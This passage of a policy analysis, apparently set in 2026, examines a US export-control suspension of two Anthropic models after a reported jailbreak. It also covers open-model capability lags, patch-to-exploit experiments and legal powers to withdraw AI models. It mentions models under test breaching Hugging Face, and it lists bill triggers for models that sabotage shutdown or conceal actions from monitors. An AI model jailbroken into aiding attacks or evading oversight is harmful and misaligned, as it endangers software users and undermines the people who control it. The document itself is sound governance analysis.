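All these figures describe how old a closed model is by the time an open one matches it. They don't predict when an open model will match a particular new closed model, and AISI warns against using its estimate to forecast when open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. As a partial check, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, six months after the launch of Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview.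 The open model had nearly caught up, though some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in exploit development when CAISI and AISI jointly tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluation company Vals found a much smaller gap in breaking into simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites WIRED. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

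The measurements may be biased, too. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it did not tune its setup for them. A lag of about six months seems a reasonable guess for hacking in general, and it is probably longer for writing difficult exploits.

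### A three-week hold against a lag of months

Suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 would let attackers do the same amount of extra damage every day until an open model caught up. A 19-day suspension would prevent about 16 percent of the extra damage if catching up took four months, and 9 percent if it took seven.

No open model caught up during the June suspension, so open models did not make it pointless. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days into the suspension, but it scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A longer hold would have protected people only until open models caught up. On June 4, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). On that estimate, even a permanent withdrawal of Fable 5 would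 have protected people for well under a year, and officials could have worked this out before they acted.

If defenders are repairing software quickly, the first weeks are the most dangerous, so a short hold can do more good than these percentages suggest. Suppose the damage on any day is proportional to the number of open flaws, and defenders can close half of those flaws each month. The table is based on an assumed lag of four months.

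| What defenders do | Share of the extra damage that a 19-day hold removes |
|---|---|
| Repair nothing | 16% |
| Repair at that pace throughout | 38% |
| Repair at that pace, but stop during the hold | 4% |

In the last case, attackers have the same unfixed flaws to exploit after the hold as they would have had before it. The hold removes only the last 19 days before open models catch up, when defenders have already fixed most of the flaws.

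The June order had some of this defect because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders until June 26. Some repairs continued because defenders still had other models. According to Mosk, by June the large companies in Project Glasswing were disclosing more than four times as many flaws as their 2025 average. But companies often disclose a flaw weeks after finding it, so the June count is weak evidence of how many they found during the suspension.

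### What defenders can repair in three weeks

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published unusually good figures on how fast it fixes flaws. Early in 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox and found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At that pace, it could fix about 270 in 19 days.

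Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the new models only in part, because its engineers had also become much better at steering them and filtering out worthless reports. A company without that experience would get less done in three weeks. Nineteen days is also about a fifth of the 90 days that, according to Mosk, researchers who find a flaw often give the vendor before publishing the details.

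A fix also protects nobody until users have installed it. In the meantime it can help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model turned eight of them into working exploits without help. Attackers no longer need a restricted model for this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes offline experiments in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks could have stolen files from someone who merely opened the attacker's web page. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the researchers could not repeat the attack on Chrome, though a stronger model might.

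A burst of repairs can make users less safe for a few days or weeks, especially those who update late. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* argues that deploying fixes is now harder than finding and fixing the flaws. That fits what happened in October 2026, when so many critical flaws became public that the people who respond to attacks were under strain, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, since the flaws are at least coming to light.

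### Early access for defenders

A staged release avoids the main defect of a complete shutdown, because vetted defenders can use the model. Mozilla predicts in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can now win "decisively". But Mozilla is one organisation that did well, while Mosk's study of Project Glasswing covers many organisations.

Mosk compared 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. If the number of flaws each group disclosed would otherwise have changed in the same proportion, any difference after the April launch is the effect of access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra findings don't seem to have overwhelmed their engineers.

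Comparing participants with Chinese firms may overstate the value of access, because the Chinese firms could not use the best public American models either. According to a social media post that Mediafax reproduces, the gain shrinks to about 40 percent when participants are compared with 26 large firms outside China. That may be a fairer measure of what restricted access adds, although it covers only the first two months. Anthropic also picked the participants, and a firm that was about to invest heavily in security might have been more likely to join.

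It is less clear that early access prevented attacks. Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Much of the fall could be due to firms disclosing more flaws. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000, and firms then disclose 2,200 while attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.6 percent without any attacks being prevented. The result does show that disclosing many more flaws did not lead to more exploitation, which had been a worry. Mosk reads the pattern as a sign that the model found flaws before attackers did. If so, early access would prevent attacks later.

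There is less evidence about OpenAI's Daybreak programme. In November OpenAI said that security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and elsewhere were using GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers to selected Daybreak customers. The announcement does not include a count of repairs.

Some people lose from a staged release. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch. They moved to other companies' software and reported about two and a half times as many flaws there, which probably made that software safer. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said, according to TechCentral, that such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. A hospital software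 maker too small for the partner list has to defend itself with weaker models than the large firms use.

Since access is worth so much, it matters who chooses the partners. Altman objected to the government choosing them, and Constantin reports that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists later came to need official approval. Officials know which organisations run power grids and payment systems, and they aren't trying to win sales. But they could exclude a firm that had annoyed the administration, and the firm might have no way to appeal. Companies aren't neutral either. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, was one of the first Glasswing partners. Published criteria for joining would limit favouritism by either side.

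Developers of open-weight models can also use staged release, but only before they publish the weights. On August 14, Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. The delay gave the partners two weeks to find existing flaws, but it could not help with flaws that became public later, such as those in the Firefox experiments.

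### Risks that begin before release

A hold on release affects customers, but the model stays on the developer's computers and staff can still use it. Even the June order, as reported, allowed Anthropic's American employees to use both models. An employee could misuse the model, or the model could do damage while working on an internal task.

Holding back a model also does not make its weights harder to steal. The risk of theft depends on how well the developer protects its computers, and limiting the model's customers does not change that. Officials would have as little control over a stolen copy as over published weights. A public order against a model might even help thieves decide which one to steal.

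Testing is itself risky, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Models under test can also attack real systems, as OpenAI's did when they breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

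## What the law lets governments do after a model's release

A government needs a legal power to hold back a model. In June 2026 the United States relied on export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. No court has decided whether that law covers a model that people use over the internet. The European Union has an explicit power to have a model withdrawn, but that power did not take effect until August.

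### How one letter can restrict a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, usually publishes lists of the items that need a licence. It can also tell a single company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, typically about particular customers in China.

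According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic privately, but Bloomberg published it on June 16. The letter cites two main provisions, and neither fits the case well.

One is section 744.22 of the export rules, which covers military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used in, or diverted to, a military-intelligence end use in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. The definition of that use is narrow, because the item must help to develop, run or maintain certain military equipment that supports an intelligence unit of the armed forces. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence if it applied.

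The letter, however, restricted access for everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, including people in allied countries. It gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times. Since the regulation covers diversion, the government could argue that any foreign user might pass the model's answers to a Chinese intelligence unit. But if that possibility is enough, BIS could require a licence for almost any useful software sold abroad.

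The other provision is section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows "interim controls", such as a letter to one person, on emerging technology that is essential to national security. But it applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about this in the June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also asked for the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use.

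Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because such letters don't follow the same process as licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true under the military-intelligence regulation, which mentions no interagency process. His argument is weaker under section 4817, unless "interim" means that Commerce may impose the control first and identify the technology later.

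Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that CAISI does this kind of assessment. But the letter went out the day after Amazon's call, so officials either evaluated the reported bypass in about a day or relied on an older evaluation of the model itself. If they relied on the older evaluation, they had known of the danger before the launch, and the bypass only made them less willing to accept it.

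Such a letter is also easy to adjust. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, after evaluating "diversion risks". Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

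### Whether using a model is an export

The deemed-export rule applies to any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. If an American company shows such technology to a French engineer in its San Francisco office, that counts as an export to France.

The rule matters for a developer's own staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that an engineer who can open the file of model weights has the technology itself. Rozenshtein adds that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

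An ordinary user of a hosted model never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review gives several reasons why such use is probably not a release:

- BIS explained in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

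The third reason bears on the government's likely reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But if object code does not count as a release just because laborious reconstruction is possible, it is hard to see why a chatbot should count as one because distillation is possible.

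Rozenshtein thinks the government has a better argument about the model's answers. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one, its answer could be an export whether or not the rules cover the model itself. This argument would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify controlling all use by foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers, which was in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

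Congress has not settled whether export controls cover foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing rules do not clearly cover it. The vote is only modest evidence, because a later vote by one chamber is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018. Export law would also fit better if models were on the control list. The Biden administration had put model weights there, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

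The export rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. This exemption does not apply if the controlled item is the model's weights, because Anthropic never published them. Anthropic may have a stronger claim to it if Commerce treats access to the model as the export, because the company had already offered that access to the public for three days.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking* makes the general objection that Congress and Commerce built export controls around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A company shipping a machine to Shanghai can identify the buyer and apply for a licence, but a company whose model answers millions of people a day knows little about most of them.

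### Why the letter reached every user

This mismatch explains why a rule about foreigners also cost Americans their access to Fable 5. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of both its own customers and the people who used Fable 5 through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the example of a sales platform or coding tool that passes its users' requests to the model. If a Brazilian employee of an Ohio company uses that tool, the company may have made a deemed export without anyone noticing.

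Partial compliance would have been risky. Suppose Fable 5 had 10 million foreign users and a nationality check blocked 99 percent of them. The remaining 100,000 would keep their access, and each could account for many unlicensed exports. The letter threatened both criminal and civil penalties, and civil liability in export law does not depend on intent. A cautious lawyer would have advised a complete shutdown even if Lutnick had not said this was the goal.

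### The limits on judicial review

Companies that object to a federal agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks support in the record, or was made without a required procedure. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department relied partly on this law.

A company cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an export-control letter. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from that act's rules on public consultation and judicial review. The main exception is for penalties, so a company could get a formal hearing by disobeying the order and then contesting the fine, though few companies would take that risk.

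A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did successfully in its California case, or that the official acted outside the statute altogether. Courts seldom accept the second argument unless the official plainly exceeded the law, so a company with the better reading of "release" might still lose. Neither argument gives a judge much reason to ask whether the jailbreak was serious.

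The statute cited in the letter may help a free-speech argument. American sanctions law bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, the export rules lack this limit. But Commerce may not use section 4817 to control technology described in the part of the sanctions law that contains the bar. If a court accepted that a model or its answers are informational materials, which is far from certain, Commerce could not base the order on the interim-controls provision and would have to rely on the military-intelligence regulation.

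The exemption from ordinary review has had critics for decades. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing a similar exemption in the previous export law. It found the exemption unnecessary, though it wanted courts to hear such cases in a way that placed little burden on foreign policy. Congress still included an exemption in the 2018 act.

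One lawsuit could have tested the government's authority. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23, claiming that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short suspension can therefore escape review if it ends before a judge rules, and the government can use the same authority again.

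Asked at the House hearing how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary pathway in the June 2 executive order. His answer is better evidence for a de facto licensing system than the anonymous accounts of OpenAI's talks with Lutnick, because he runs the export controls and spoke publicly.

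### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power specifically for restricting AI models after their release. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The July 13 draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the model down.

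The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use those abilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it
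- the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

All four exclude events during structured testing. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The model would stay off in the meantime unless the court intervened.

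The bill would almost certainly not have authorised the June suspension. Amazon's researchers made Fable 5 do something Anthropic did not want, but nobody was hurt, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. For misuse by people, the bill comes close to the strictest form of the third position, in which a government waits for an injury before acting. It sets a much lower threshold for models that act on their own, since a single act of concealment would be enough to allow action even if it did no harm.

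Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) identifies another gap in the bill. It might not have covered the breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, because that attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also does not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights, because a covered company has to run the system and offer it as a service.

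A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The draft sets no maximum length for an order and no deadline for the court, so it lacks the fixed period that would make an order a pause rather than a ban.

On November 26 the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. Under a second bipartisan bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is much like the break-even test. Democrats will control Congress from January, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they plan to set limits on AI, but President Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)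 predicts some openings for bipartisan agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### What the American states can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act does not let any official stop a release or withdraw a model. An earlier California bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

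New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has a similar history. The legislature first passed a version that banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version it later agreed on with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and follows California's approach of disclosure, incident reports and fines. Regulators in either state could punish a developer for hiding a danger, but could not block a model whose dangers the developer had disclosed.

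States can also restrict a particular use of a model already on the market. In 2025, for example, Illinois barred companies from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. People there can still use the same model to write code or plan a holiday, so the restriction is far narrower than a withdrawal.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that under a November summary from Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, states would instead keep laws that protect people better than the federal law.

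### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies like Anthropic train general-purpose models, and many systems may run on a single model.

Article 82 comes closer than any American law to directly addressing restriction after approval. It applies when a national authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that the system complies with the act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then give the company a deadline for removing the risk. It must also inform the European Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. The risk does not have to be new, so an authority could act because it had reinterpreted old evidence.

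A model such as Fable 5 is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. If a hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, Article 82 could apply to that product but not to the model's other uses. The article has little application for now, because no system can be said to comply with a duty that does not yet apply. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for most listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

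Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act cover the models themselves. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the act. The office may also investigate a systemic risk, for example after a panel of independent scientists warns of a concrete danger at EU level. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code.

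Article 93 then lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its duties under the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, which was Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. Penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach the same amount after 70 days of noncompliance.

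The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall, which are stronger measures, does not repeat that condition. Read literally, the act lets the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to require a new filter. A court would be very unlikely to accept this reading, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and the Commission would have to explain why a milder one was not enough.

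The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can also ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

The Commission could not have used these powers against Fable 5 in June. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the American order. There appear to have been no publicly known withdrawals or recalls under Article 93 since then.

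A European regulator has restricted a released chatbot under another law. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published its reasons and then a list of changes it wanted, such as clearer information for users and age checks. OpenAI made enough of these changes for the service to return after four weeks. The danger was quite different, but the regulator acted as quickly as the Commerce Department did and still told the company how to restore its service.

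### How European courts treat approved products

The words "necessary and appropriate" are open to broad interpretation, and the Commission's first order under them will probably be challenged in court. The judges can draw on earlier rulings about precautionary measures against products that regulators had approved.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU had authorised it, but some scientists feared that it bred resistant bacteria which could pass to people and make a related medicine useless. The EU's scientific committee advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk, but the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, banned it in 1998. Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

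The court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. But an authority need not prove that the danger is real if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the risk. Politicians may also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Pfizer lost because studies and several expert reports supported the link to resistance.

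The judgment rules out the catastrophe principle in EU law, since the mere possibility of harm is not enough to justify a restriction. It also counts against the third position, because the court let the ban stand without proof that virginiamycin had harmed anyone. The duty to answer the scientific advisers would matter most for AI. If the testers had cleared a model, officials could still restrict it, but they would have to explain in technical terms why they disagreed with the testers.

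The EU had approved neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, but in 2013 the Commission banned many of their uses after reports of bee deaths and a new assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. Bayer challenged the restrictions, and the General Court upheld them in 2018. The court held that new studies that raise concern are enough to start a review before an approval expires, but that the Commission then bears the burden of showing that the substance no longer meets the conditions for approval. It can meet that burden by showing that later science or stricter rules have undermined the original conclusion, even if uncertainty remains. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

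An approval shifts the burden of proof to the authority, as defenders of a reviewed model would want, but the burden is fairly light. The Commission had to discredit the reasons for the approval, not prove that the insecticides were killing bee colonies. In a dispute over a model, the reviewers' records would therefore be the central evidence, since they would show which findings the reviewers had already taken into account when they cleared it.

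A third judgment shows that companies can win. On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled most of the similar limits that BASF had challenged on the insecticide fipronil. The danger to bees may have been as real as in Bayer's case, but the court annulled the limits because the Commission had not assessed what they would cost compared with doing nothing, even though its own 2000 guidance required this. If a European official had sent the June letter, the obvious ground for an appeal would have been that no one had published a comparison of a shutdown with a new filter.

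In cases like these, judges give the authorities wide discretion on technical matters, and rulings take years. Bayer waited five years for its first judgment and lost. A developer whose model earns most of its money within months would need the court to suspend the order at once, and the court refused Pfizer's request for such a suspension in 1999.

### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has no general statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot order anyone to withdraw one. Other regulators have powers over particular harms. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop misusing personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that seriously breaches its safety duties. Neither power is designed for a model that helps people attack computer networks. If British officials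 had received Amazon's report first, they could have asked Anthropic to act but would have struggled to compel it.

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company in China must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it releases a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Registration gives the company little protection afterwards. If the service breaks the rules, the regulator can order corrections, and it can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The rules forbid a wide range of political content as well as dangerous material, so the regulator can suspend a service for reasons that would not count as safety elsewhere. The company can formally ask for reconsideration or sue, but it will need the same regulator's goodwill for its next product.

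### The powers compared

The table leaves out California, New York and the United Kingdom, where no official has a general power to withdraw a frontier model.

| Power | Trigger | Evidence required | Speed | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, on the regulation cited in June | No published standard | Same day | Until Commerce changes it | No ordinary review; constitutional claims, or a claim that the order exceeds the statute |
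| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | A covered incident | A finding that it has already happened | As soon as practicable | No limit | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| EU, Article 82 | A compliant high-risk system still presents a risk | An evaluation by the national authority | Deadline set by the authority | Until the risk is gone | National courts |
| EU, Article 93 | Breach of duties, or systemic risk | A substantiated concern for new safeguards; necessity and proportionality for withdrawal | Usually at least ten working days | No limit | General Court within two months |
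| China, 2023 rules | A registered service breaks the rules | The regulator's finding | No fixed waiting period | Until the regulator is satisfied | Reconsideration or a lawsuit |

The American letter is the fastest of these powers and the hardest to challenge, but it was written with AI least in mind. Article 93 requires better reasons, but the Commission has not yet shown that it can evaluate a model quickly enough for the result to matter. None of the five powers lapses automatically after a set period if officials don't renew it. An official who wanted to pause a model for three weeks while testers checked a report would have to write that limit into the order, and these laws would not require a successor to keep to it.
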